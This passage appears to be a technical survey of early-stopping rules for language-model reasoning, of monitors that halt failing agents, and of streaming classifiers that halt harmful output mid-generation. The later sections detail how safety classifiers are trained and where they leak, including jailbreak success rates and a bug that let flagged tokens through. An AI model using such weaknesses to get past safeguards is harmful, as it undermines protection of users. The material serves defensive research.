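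They then fine-tuned the model to propose stopping points, so that the classifier only had to check those. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded early stops that gave the right answer, which changed the target from agreement to correctness. Across four benchmarks, the full system cut the average length from 4,799 to 1,290 tokens, while accuracy fell from 74.9% to 74.2%. The fine-tuning data came from MATH500, which is also one of the test sets, so the reduction there, from 3,962 to 635 tokens, may not carry over to new problems.

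Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, look at what kind of reasoning the model is doing. They found that models mostly restate the problem and recall definitions before reaching the right answer, then mostly verify and conclude. A small classifier labels each step, and the system tracks

R = constructive steps / (constructive steps + evaluative steps)

With six constructive and four evaluative steps, R is 0.6. The system stops when R has been at or below a threshold for five steps in a row. This cut token use by 20–50% on standard benchmarks at similar accuracy. On two harder sets, it cut token use by 10–37%, but accuracy fell by 4–14% on one and 1.8–5.5% on the other. One likely reason for these losses is that models also find their mistakes by checking, so the rule may stop a model just before it corrects one.

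### Learning when to stop from recorded reasoning

All these methods need someone to choose a threshold. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, instead train a policy to decide when to stop. Their system, StreamStop, limits how long an agent thinks before each action without ending the run.

For each recorded decision, they forced an action every 16 tokens. The label y_t is 1 if the action at checkpoint t matched the one chosen after full reasoning, and 0 otherwise. If the policy stops at checkpoint t with probability p_t, the chance that it first stops there is

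q_t = p_t × (1 − p_0)(1 − p_1)…(1 − p_{t−1})

Training maximises

J = Σ q_t γ^t y_t

where γ is slightly below 1 and penalises delay. With γ = 0.99, waiting for another ten checkpoints, or 160 tokens, multiplies the reward by 0.904. This is worthwhile only if agreement rises enough to compensate, for example from 0.80 to at least 0.885. Because the recordings contain a label for every checkpoint, training can compute J exactly without trying out different stops. A separate 1.7-billion-parameter model reads the reasoning, so StreamStop doesn't need the agent's internal activations.

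On WebShop with Qwen3.8-27B, StreamStop used 42% fewer reasoning tokens per episode and succeeded 42.8% of the time, compared with 43.0% for full reasoning. A fixed limit that used about as many tokens achieved 39.0%. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, StreamStop halved the same model's reasoning, and success fell from 52.1% to 49.2%, a difference smaller than the variation between repeats. The action after full reasoning can be wrong, so Oh and Lee trained only on successful episodes to reduce the risk of preserving mistakes.

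A system can also set the budget before reasoning starts. In *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026) predict how accuracy on each question will grow with more tokens, then give more tokens to the questions where the extra tokens should help most. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy by up to 7.9 points over an equal split of the same budget. A version that predicted the whole accuracy curve from hidden states helped only at small budgets, and did worse than an equal split above roughly 100 tokens per question. Predictions made before reasoning starts also can't take into account anything that happens during it.

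### An audit of ten methods

In a November 2026 audit, Nguyen and colleagues compared ten stopping methods on five models and eight benchmarks covering maths, science, general knowledge, coding and factual accuracy. They recorded one full chain per question, applied every method to that chain, and counted the tokens used for checks. The table shows average accuracy on the maths, science and general-knowledge benchmarks for three of the models.

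| Method | Signal | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-4B | R1-Qwen3-8B | Efficiency, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | – | 82.4% | 80.2% | 76.6% | – |
| Statistical Early Exit | Uncertainty during reasoning | 82.4% | 80.2% | 76.6% | 0.19 |
| PUMA | Repetition and trial answers | 79.9% | 65.1% | 73.8% | 0.28 |
| DEER | Confidence in a trial answer | 77.3% | 68.6% | 72.7% | 0.38 |
| EntroCut | Entropy | 77.3% | 70.0% | 71.4% | 0.38 |
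| Answer Convergence | Ten matching trial answers | 74.1% | 65.6% | 72.1% | 0.29 |
| DynaSor | Consistency of trial answers | 70.9% | 51.9% | 62.8% | 0.29 |
| DTSR-1 | Model's rating of its own reasoning | 70.4% | 52.9% | 52.3% | 0.28 |
| Thought Calibration | Probe on hidden states | 66.1% | 30.8% | 55.3% | 0.22 |
| CoDE-Stop | Changes in confidence | 60.1% | 53.2% | 50.8% | 0.25 |
| TERMINATOR | Larger trained predictor | 45.0% | 57.2% | 28.6% | 0.09 |
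| No reasoning | – | 38.1% | 46.9% | 26.9% | – |

The efficiency score compares each method with an oracle that uses the answer key to find the shortest of 12 budgets that gives a correct answer. For each of a range of accuracy targets, it divides the tokens the oracle needs by the tokens the method needs, counting zero if the method never reaches the target. The score is the average of these ratios and can't exceed 1. The highest score in the audit was 0.47.

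Statistical Early Exit kept its accuracy but saved few tokens. DEER and EntroCut were more efficient, but lost 5 points of accuracy on gpt-oss-20b and 10 to 12 on Qwen3.5-4B. Part of the gap to the oracle comes from luck, though. If a model switches at random between the right answer and a wrong one, at least one of the 12 budgets will almost certainly give the right answer, but a rule without the answer key can't identify which budget that is.

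The settings may also explain some of the losses. PUMA lost 15 points on Qwen3.5-4B, but the audit required 90% confidence in a trial answer instead of the 98% that Min and colleagues required. On the same model, Thought Calibration did worse than answering without reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on competition maths and tested it on a wider range of tasks, whereas Datta and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same kinds of task.

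Coding was harder for most methods. A forced solution starts with imports and function declarations, which reveal little about whether the model has found an algorithm. Even with longer trial answers, EntroCut lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 53.0% to 38.5%, close to the 35.6% the model scored without reasoning. On the factual benchmarks, DEER lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy to 46.5%, below the 52.4% the model scored without reasoning, and used more tokens.

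A model may keep reasoning after the end-of-reasoning marker. After early stops, Qwen3.5-4B seemed to continue reasoning in its answer nearly half the time, while gpt-oss-20b almost never did. This count relies partly on words such as "wait", so it may include some ordinary answers. Stopping early also leaves a less complete explanation. In 63 of 64 comparisons where the answer was right, an AI judge scored the shortened reasoning lower on how well it supported the answer.

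### Losing late corrections

A model can keep the same wrong answer for a long time before correcting it. A rule based on repeated agreement can't distinguish such an answer from one that will never change.

Zhou and colleagues measured changes in both directions on MATH500. They first took 379 cases where a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the right answer and sampled four continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and all four continuations kept the right answer in 348 of the cases.

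Corrections were more common among long chains. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, answer changes in chains that were still running added a total of 8.5 accuracy points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 20 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Plots of accuracy against length can hide this improvement because chains on easier problems finish first and drop out of the average.

Stopping a chain when its trial answers agreed prevented many of these corrections. On held-out chains from the smaller model, it cut token use by 42% but lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%. For the larger model, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 61.3%. Even an oracle that stopped each chain at its best checkpoint raised accuracy by only 1.8 and 2.5 points. The test sets had only 110 and 80 chains, but the losses are much larger than the possible gains. Stopping too early was also the main cause of failure for most methods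 in the audit.

Zhou and colleagues also inserted a false correction into 90 chains that had the right answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was right only 32% of the time, but when allowed to continue, it ended with the right answer 94% of the time. A rule that waits for several matching answers might avoid some of these errors, but only if the model recovers before the rule stops it.

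On other tasks, continuing may do more harm. Nguyen and colleagues took chains that one method had stopped at a correct answer and checked the answers at later stopping points. For R1-Qwen3-8B, about 21% of the later answers were wrong on HaluEval, a factual benchmark, compared with under 2% on MATH500. Some of these reversals come from randomness in the forced answers. In 23 of 56 reversals from a small sample of unstable chains, the forced answer changed even though the written reasoning kept the same candidate answer.

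Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, use calibration data to directly limit lost corrections, the share of questions that full reasoning gets right and early stopping gets wrong. With a 5% limit, their learned rule saved 10 to 17 percentage points more tokens than a fixed budget on free-form maths with Qwen3 models, and its accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points below full reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge benchmark, the fixed budget saved more on average. Changing the limit changed which method used less compute in 8 of 15 settings, so an operator needs to compare the two methods on its own questions and at its own limit.

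## Stopping agents that are likely to fail

Ending a chain of reasoning early still gives an answer. Halting an agent partway through a task usually gives nothing, so each halted run that would have succeeded is a lost success, and the only direct benefit is the compute saved. Suppose a monitor avoids a share g of the agent's total running cost, adds a share m for its own checks, and halts a share f of the runs that would have succeeded. The cost per success is then multiplied by

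(1 − g + m) / (1 − f)

Halting agents early lowers the cost per success only if g > m + f, where g is the share of the total cost that halting avoids, m is the share that the monitor adds, and f is the share of good runs that it halts. For example, a monitor that avoids 20% of the cost, adds 1% and halts 5% of the good runs lowers the cost per success by about 15%. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives this condition and uses it to explain why some accurate monitors lose money.

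### Reported savings

Some of the largest reported savings come from probes. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict failure from the agent's activations at the end of each of its first six actions. The agents, three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, played TextCraft, a game of crafting items from recipes, and shopped on WebShop. Each of the six checks had its own threshold. Ruan and colleagues searched 46,656 combinations of false-alarm limits for the one that saved the most while letting a target share of the runs that would have succeeded finish.

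With a target of 90%, the best results were savings of 60.2% of generated tokens on TextCraft and 54.9% on WebShop. The same two agents saved 45.0% and 41.5% with a target of 95%. Using only one check, chosen in the same way, saved 40.1% and 8.3% at the 90% target. The difference is large on WebShop because that probe's AUROC was only 0.59 after the first action but reached 0.90 by the third. An agent checked only once must therefore be judged early from a poor signal or later, when much of the possible saving is gone.

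Wang and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to monitor repair agents. It reads the issue and the agent's last eight steps. They trained it on final outcomes, and on the share of the issue's failing tests that the code passed at each stage. They also trained it to rank successful runs above failed runs of the same issue at a similar stage, which should teach it more than how hard the issue is. The monitor raises no alarms in the first 20 steps.

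At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the monitor caught 30.5% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures and saved 20.4% of the tokens. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%. With new thresholds but no retraining, the same monitor saved 14.6–16.0% on three other agents, including Gemini 3 Flash, whose internal activations and token probabilities outsiders cannot access.

*EarlyEval* cut agents' steps by 13–26% on three benchmarks. The 26% is for SWE-bench Verified, and 10.6 percentage points of it come from stopping runs that it predicts will succeed. Stopping those runs is reasonable when the only purpose is to score the agent. In one run, for example, the agent made the correct one-line fix at step 23 and then spent 22 more steps testing. Stopping only the predicted failures saved 15.4% of steps, and 96.7% of those predictions were right. But *EarlyEval* learns from other agents' runs on the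 same tasks and, on this benchmark, compares the agent's work with the reference patch. A monitor watching an agent fix a new bug would have no such runs or patch to use.

Liang and colleagues' monitor is also separate from the agent and leaves it unchanged. It averages the scores of five fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, each of which reads the step count and the last three actions with their results. Like E-valuator, it sets its threshold from the highest scores in successful runs. On SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, it kept 99.0% of the successes but caught only 6 of 119 failures. The cost per success fell by 4.5%.

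On a subset of SWE-bench Pro, the same threshold halted 27.8% of Luna's successful runs instead of the intended 5%. Total spending fell by about 45%, but solved tasks fell from 144 to 104. Successful runs were somewhat longer on this benchmark, which gave the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

Liang and colleagues also asked larger models to judge the same excerpts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the agent on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5 was best at distinguishing failing runs from successful ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.56 for the small monitor. Stopping runs based on its judgments avoided 16.0% of the agent's cost, but the judging added 44.9%.

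| Monitor | Agent and tasks | Good runs halted | Net compute saved | Change in cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B, TextCraft | 10% (target) | 60% | −56% |
| Ruan and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, WebShop | 10% (target) | 55% | −50% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-bench Verified | 4.8% | 20% | −16% |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-bench Verified | 1.0% | 5% | −4.5% |
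| Liang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-bench Pro | 27.8% | 45% | −24% |
| Liang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench Pro | 8.4% | 36% | −31% |
| Claude Opus 5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench Verified | 4.3% | −29% | +35% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because Liang and colleagues measured dollars and the others measured tokens, and Ruan and colleagues' figures leave out the compute needed to read the activations. I would also be careful with the last column, because the cost per success can fall even when many fewer tasks get solved. That is acceptable if there are plenty of other tasks to use the savings on, but not if every bug needs fixing.

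A monitor can also catch most failures but save very little, because its alarms come too late. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network that updates, after each step, its estimate of the probability that the run will fail within the next H steps, where H is the *warning horizon*. With longer horizons, the monitor raised alarms earlier but sometimes caught fewer failures, because the signs of a failure are fainter when it is still far off.

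With thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate, the *PrefixGuard* monitor caught 56–93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Two simpler monitors caught 81–100% on three of the four benchmarks, but they raised their first alarm later, with an average of 3–12% of the run left, compared with 15–39% for *PrefixGuard*. Catching half of failures with 30% of the run left would avoid 15% of the steps in failed runs, more than the 4.5% avoided by catching 90% of failures with 5% left.

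### Hard tasks or bad runs

A monitor can save a lot of compute without distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent attempts 50 easy tasks, each with a 90% chance of success, and 50 hard tasks, each with a 5% chance. If all runs are equally long, halting every run on a hard task after a tenth of its steps saves 45% of the compute. It loses 2.5 of the 47.5 expected successes, a false-alarm rate of 5.3%. These figures would look good in the table above, but the monitor's within-task AUROC is 0.5 because it treats all runs on the same task alike.

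Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether real monitors work this way, using collections of runs in which each model attempted each task several times. The largest contains 80,036 coding runs by three Llama-3 models. In these data, the pooled AUROC is almost no guide to the within-task AUROC. The table shows both measures for two predictors. One reads the first few turns of a run. The other ignores the run and uses only the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the task.

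| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Failure rate of other attempts | 0.945 | 0.50 |

Other early monitors did no better within tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt Automata, a method that summarises a run as a path through a small set of states. Their version matched the published pooled AUROC of about 0.80 on complete runs, but scored 0.507 within tasks after one turn. *EarlyEval*'s pooled AUROC reached 0.72 before the agent had done anything, at which point its within-task AUROC is necessarily 0.5. After five steps, its within-task AUROC was still between 0.45 and 0.52 on runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B.

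Probes on the hidden states of two other models had an average within-task AUROC of 0.51 over the first one to ten turns. The activations contained plenty of information about which code repository the agent was working on and how long the run had become, but little about which attempts would fail. For one of the two models, the data ruled out an AUROC above about 0.55, but not a weak signal of around 0.53.

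Among Llama runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, so the increase isn't just due to short runs dropping out. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 even after twenty turns.

Stronger models' failures were also harder to predict. Across 17 models on LiveClawBench, a benchmark covering ten kinds of task, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose (correlation −0.66), from 0.83 for the weakest model to 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Perhaps weak models fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a broken command, while strong models' failed runs look much like their successful ones until the final tests. The models also differ in other ways, so capability may not be the cause.

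### How good a monitor needs to be

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under fixed token budgets and counted how many different tasks each policy solved. Each policy repeatedly chose a task and drew one of that task's recorded runs at random, and the run's tokens counted against the budget. The best policies chose tasks by their estimated chance of success per token, starting from another model's record on the same tasks. With 2 million tokens, one such policy solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for a policy that went through the tasks in turn and 173 for one given the true success rates.

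On a second model's runs, adding the Automata monitor, which could abort a run after five turns, reduced the number of solved tasks by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget. These differences were too small to distinguish from zero. Using the monitor alone solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks alone, and was no better than going through the tasks in turn.

They then simulated monitors of different quality. Aborting after five turns helped only once the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. If the monitor's errors were concentrated on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. The real early monitors had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55.

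These thresholds show when aborting improves a policy that already chooses its tasks well, so they don't apply to every system. With a small budget, such a policy mostly attempts tasks with a high predicted chance of success, which leaves few failures to abort. This is probably why even a perfect monitor didn't help Qwen3-Coder-480B with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens and only began to help at 25 million. But an agent that must attempt every task once can't choose its tasks this way. In my example of 100 tasks, aborting saved 45% of the compute with a within-task AUROC of 0.5.

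### Which savings survive

The challenge mostly affects how we interpret Ruan and colleagues' token savings, which are real measurements on tasks that the probes had not trained on. Their AUROC of 0.86 after one action pools different tasks, so it doesn't show that the probe can tell a bad attempt from a good one at the same task. A predictor that reads only the task might save a similar number of tokens, and could do so before the agent starts. But these were small models, and the LiveClawBench results suggest that small models' failures are easier to detect. Ruan and colleagues' data contain four or eight attempts at each task, so a within-task AUROC could settle whether the probe recognises bad attempts.

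*EarlyEval* still works for scoring benchmarks. Knowing which tasks are hard helps estimate an agent's overall score, and *EarlyEval*'s scores ranked 16 agents on SWE-bench Verified almost exactly as full runs did. It is much less convincing as a monitor that decides whether to abandon a user's task.

Wang and colleagues' monitor should depend less on issue difficulty, because it waits 20 steps and trains on pairs from the same issue, but difficulty still seems to account for much of its performance. When given only the issue, without the recent steps, it caught 22.8% of failures at the 5% false-alarm limit, compared with 30.5% for the full version.

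Their restart experiment tests this more directly. If a flagged run has gone wrong, its value V_t should be well below V_0, the value of a fresh attempt. At a looser threshold, meant to allow 25% false alarms, the monitor halted 194 of 500 runs. Wang and colleagues' percentages imply that 80 of these would have succeeded if left alone. When they restarted all 194 from scratch with a full budget, 81 succeeded, so the flagged runs were on average no worse than fresh attempts. The monitor had mostly flagged tasks on which the agent does badly rather than attempts that had gone unusually badly.

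The monitor still saves tokens when the user is willing to give up on hard tasks, but plain restarts are mostly a waste for this agent. They did better with the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, raising its success rate by 2.6 percentage points at the 10% threshold. This fits the finding that weaker models' bad runs are easier to detect.

### Agents that change direction

Research tasks may be harder to monitor than coding tasks because the agent can easily abandon a bad idea. *Last Step Matters* tested five models on two sets of web research questions and one set of expert-level questions, and asked for the agent's confidence at every step. The average AUROC of these confidence ratings was 0.85 at the final step, but no more than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 after 90% of the run.

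This may be partly because these agents often change direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change, such as "let me try a different approach", and the average was 8.5 per run. So low confidence at step 10 may be about a line of search that the agent drops at step 12. Confidence became much more informative after the last change of direction.

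A stopping rule based on low stated confidence would be much less accurate halfway through a run than at the end. Halfway through, 68% of runs with a stated confidence below 80% went on to fail, compared with 62% of all runs. Of the runs with confidence below 80% at the end, 95% failed.

Mid-run confidence was more informative on TerminalBench, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through for three models. Commands in TerminalBench change files, so an early mistake can limit what the agent can do later. All of these AUROCs pool different tasks, and the halfway point is known only after a run ends, so a live monitor would probably do worse.

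The paper also compared two ways to use confidence. One made the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence fell below 80% during a run. The other let each run finish, then started again if the final confidence was below 90%, telling the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting after a finished run was more accurate with both models tested and on all three benchmarks. The two methods differ in more than timing, so the comparison doesn't prove that waiting caused the improvement. However, letting a run finish does avoid interrupting one that would have succeeded.

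### When intervening does more harm than good

Even accurate predictions can lead to worse results if the intervention disrupts runs that were going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that predicted failure on new tasks with a pooled AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the conversation. With MiniMax-M2.1 on HotpotQA, undoing actions lowered the success rate from 64% to 38%. The best version of the intervention lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate by 2.3 points and left GLM-4.7's unchanged.

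Whether an intervention helps depends on three rates:

- p, the share of runs that fail without it;
- r, the share of those failures that it turns into successes (the rescue rate);
- d, the share of the successes that it turns into failures (the disruption rate).

Out of all runs, it rescues a share pr and disrupts a share (1 − p)d. The success rate therefore changes by

pr − (1 − p)d

This is positive when pr + pd > d, or

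p > d / (r + d)

Vasudev and colleagues estimated these rates for Qwen3-8B in a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The agent failed 89% of the time. The intervention rescued 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes. The break-even failure rate is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, so intervening should help. Out of 1,000 runs, it would rescue about 107 of the 890 failures and disrupt about 62 of the 110 successes, a gain of 4.5 percentage points.

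In the full test on 202 tasks, the best version raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The pilot correctly pointed to a gain but overestimated its size. At the full test's failure rate of 94%, the pilot's estimates of r and d would predict a gain of about 8 points, compared with the actual 2.8. A pilot with so few successes can't measure d precisely, so I would want a comfortable margin above the break-even rate before turning on an intervention.

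The same calculation shows why interventions are more likely to lower the success rate on HotpotQA. MiniMax fails only 36% of the time there, so r would have to be at least 1.8 times d to break even. All the lost successes that Vasudev and colleagues traced on this benchmark came from interventions at the first two steps, when the agent was already about to answer correctly. Undoing the answer often led the agent to abandon it and start searching, which triggered further interventions.

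With Qwen3-8B, the success rate was 57% without intervention, 51% when the trained predictor triggered interventions, and 49% with random interventions at the same rate. Even a perfect predictor, which intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, would have raised the three models' success rates by just 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have raised them by 7 to 11 points, although a real system would need some way to tell which result was better.

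Halting a run outright has a rescue rate of zero, so it can't raise the success rate on the task, but restarting can. The same condition applies if we restart only the runs that a monitor flags, with p now being the share of flagged runs that would have failed. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 114 of the 194 flagged runs would have failed, so p = 59%. They tried restarting from scratch, and also giving the new attempt optional access to the old attempt's code changes but not its conversation history.

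| Type of restart | Rescued, of 114 failures | Disrupted, of 80 successes | Break-even p | Change in overall success rate | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 23 | 22 | 58% | +0.2 points | 18% |
| With the old code changes available | 33 | 7 | 23% | +5.2 points | 44% |

The alarms were the same in both cases. Keeping the code changes helped mainly when the monitor had wrongly halted a run, because the new attempt could reuse a fix that already worked. It also used more tokens, partly because each flagged run continued until the agent had finished its current edits. Keeping the changes lowered the share of alarms that had to be correct for restarting to break even from 58% to 23%, so about three in four alarms could be wrong before restarting did more harm than good.

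## Halting harmful output while it is being written

A bad patch usually does no damage until someone uses it, but a harmful answer can do damage before it is finished. If the third paragraph gives working instructions for a weapon, the reader already has them, and halting in the fifth is too late. Let Y = 1 now mean that the finished output contains harmful content. The probability that Y = 1 reaches 1 as soon as harmful text appears and can't fall again. Harmful outputs are also much rarer than failed ones, so most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it is very accurate.

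### Predicting harm and detecting it

A monitor can predict whether the finished output will be harmful or detect whether the text so far already is. Suppose that half of the answers that begin with a general description of a chemical reaction go on to give dangerous instructions, and the other half stay at textbook level. After the description, a perfect predictor would give a 0.5 probability of harm, while a perfect detector would find no harm yet. Halting then prevents all the harm but also cuts off every textbook answer. Waiting until the detector finds harm lets the textbook answers finish, but the reader may see the first dangerous sentence.

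The training labels largely determine which of these a classifier learns. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained safeguards for the AI company Anthropic using labels for whole outputs. One classifier screens the user's prompt. Another scores the output after every token, and the system stops the output as soon as a score crosses a threshold. The output classifier's loss compares the score p_t at every token with the label y of the whole output:

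loss = λ × (next-token prediction loss) + Σ BCE(y, p_t)

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, and the first term is for regularisation. The classifier is trained by ordinary regression on final outcomes, so it learns to predict them.

The plain loss doesn't account for a halt being permanent. Suppose a harmless output gets scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would halt it at the second token, but the loss at the third token is only 0.22. Sharma and colleagues therefore use the highest score so far, which gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8 and raises the third token's loss to 1.61. A single spike in a harmless output now raises the loss at every later token. But only the highest-scoring token then receives a gradient, which can make training unstable. They therefore start with the ordinary scores and move gradually to the maximum over the first three quarters of training.

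With classifiers for chemical-weapons content, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased compute by 23.7%.

Flagging harmful output in time doesn't help if the software halts it too late. During earlier testing, an implementation error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an output. One report seemed to show that the whole system had been defeated, until Sharma and colleagues traced the result to this error.

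### Probes that read every token

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed to detect harmful output by reading activations that the guarded model has already computed. A linear probe turns the activations from all layers into one score per token, z_t, where positive means harmful. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

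A probe's score can jump on a single harmless token, and one such jump is enough to halt an answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens during training. If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores +8, the average is −3.25, still well on the harmless side. In deployment they use an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number.

Smoothing also delays the halt. If the scores change from −4 to +2 when harmful text begins, the 16-token average becomes positive only at the eleventh harmful token.

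The second change is to the loss. In the example of the chemical reaction, an ordinary loss with whole-output labels pushes the score for the opening description towards a probability of 0.5, although the description is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position by

w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ)

where z̄_t is the smoothed score, the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1, a position with a score of +3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with −3. In a harmful output, the probe can therefore call the opening harmless at almost no penalty, as long as it recognises the harmful part later. In a harmless output, most of the weight falls on the most suspicious position, which is where a false alarm would occur. This moves the probe from prediction towards detection without labels for individual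 tokens.

On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. But Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, however late, and they acknowledge that this may understate the attacks' success.

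In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, which reads the prompt and response together. The system then combines the two scores. The table compares this system with earlier versions. The last column counts attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Compute | Refusals on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found |
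|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One classifier for prompt and response together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system's clearest gain is that it needs less computation. The evidence that it refuses fewer queries is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the two-stage system without a probe refused less than the final one. The evidence for better protection is also weak. At the oldest system's rate, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

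They measured the final refusal rate in a *shadow deployment*, in which the classifiers score real traffic without blocking it. This avoids losing the final outcomes of runs that a monitor would have halted.

### Labelling where the harm begins

A classifier can learn directly which parts of an output are harmful if each part is labelled in its training data. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built a dataset of 29,000 responses in which a language model had marked the harmful sentences. They labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in those sentences as harmful. Even in harmful responses to harmful prompts, only 46% of the sentences were harmful, so the label of a whole response is wrong for many of its sentences.

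Their Streaming Content Monitor learns from both the word labels and the response labels. A further loss term makes the two agree:

−log(1 − r + r × m)

Here r is the score for the whole response and m is the highest token score. If r = 0.9 and m = 0.2, this loss is 1.27. If m rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. The monitor halts a response once it has flagged k tokens. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision, the share of halts that were correct, from about 0.84 to 0.98, but lowered the share of harmful responses caught from about 0.99 to 0.91.

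The version with 7 billion parameters caught 97.2% of harmful responses and halted 2.3% of harmless ones. A classifier of the same size, trained on complete responses and applied to every prefix, caught 98.4% but halted 36.8% of harmless responses. When it judged complete responses, it wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless ones. Repeated checking increases false alarms for any classifier, and this one had also not been trained to judge unfinished text.

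On average, the Streaming Content Monitor halted harmful responses after 18% of their tokens. This figure measures how much of a response the reader would see, but not how much of that text was harmful. Harmful words were spread roughly evenly through these responses, so some had probably appeared before the halt.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) labels the *onset* of harm, which is the first character of the earliest passage that makes a response unsafe. Tokens before the onset count as safe and later ones as unsafe, and the 16 tokens on either side of the onset get extra weight. HaloGuard halts a response if one token has a harm probability of at least 0.975, or if two in a row have at least 0.70. The first condition catches very short harmful answers, and the second catches answers that become harmful more gradually.

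By contrast, Qwen3Guard-Stream, which Lenin and colleagues use for comparison, gets its labels from rollouts. Its developers sampled continuations from every prefix, looked for the earliest prefix whose continuations were mostly unsafe, and had a language model confirm it. That prefix can end before any harmful text appears, so these labels are partly predictions.

The reader sees any harmful text that appears between the onset of harm and the halt, no matter how accurate the labels are. Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short buffer of text for the most severe kinds of harm. A buffer of 11 tokens would hide all the harmful text in the smoothing example and, at 50 tokens per second, would delay the answer by about a fifth of a second.

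### Classifiers that judge the prompt

A classifier can appear to detect harm early by classifying the prompt and ignoring the response. In Li and colleagues' data, 98.8% of harmful responses answered harmful prompts, compared with 37.5% of harmless responses. A rule that halted every response to a harmful prompt would catch 98.8% of harmful responses, with a false-alarm rate of 37.5%. The 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on complete responses performed almost the same, catching 98.4% with a false-alarm rate of 36.8%. That might be a coincidence, since the 1.5-billion-parameter version had a false-alarm rate of only 21%. The Streaming Content Monitor must use the response, because its false-alarm rate was 2.3%.

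Lenin and colleagues tested for this shortcut with 332 pairs of responses. The two responses in each pair answer the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. A classifier handles a pair correctly only if it halts the harmful response and not the safe one. The first version of HaloGuard did so in 13.9% of pairs, halted both responses in 45.8%, and halted neither in 40.4%.

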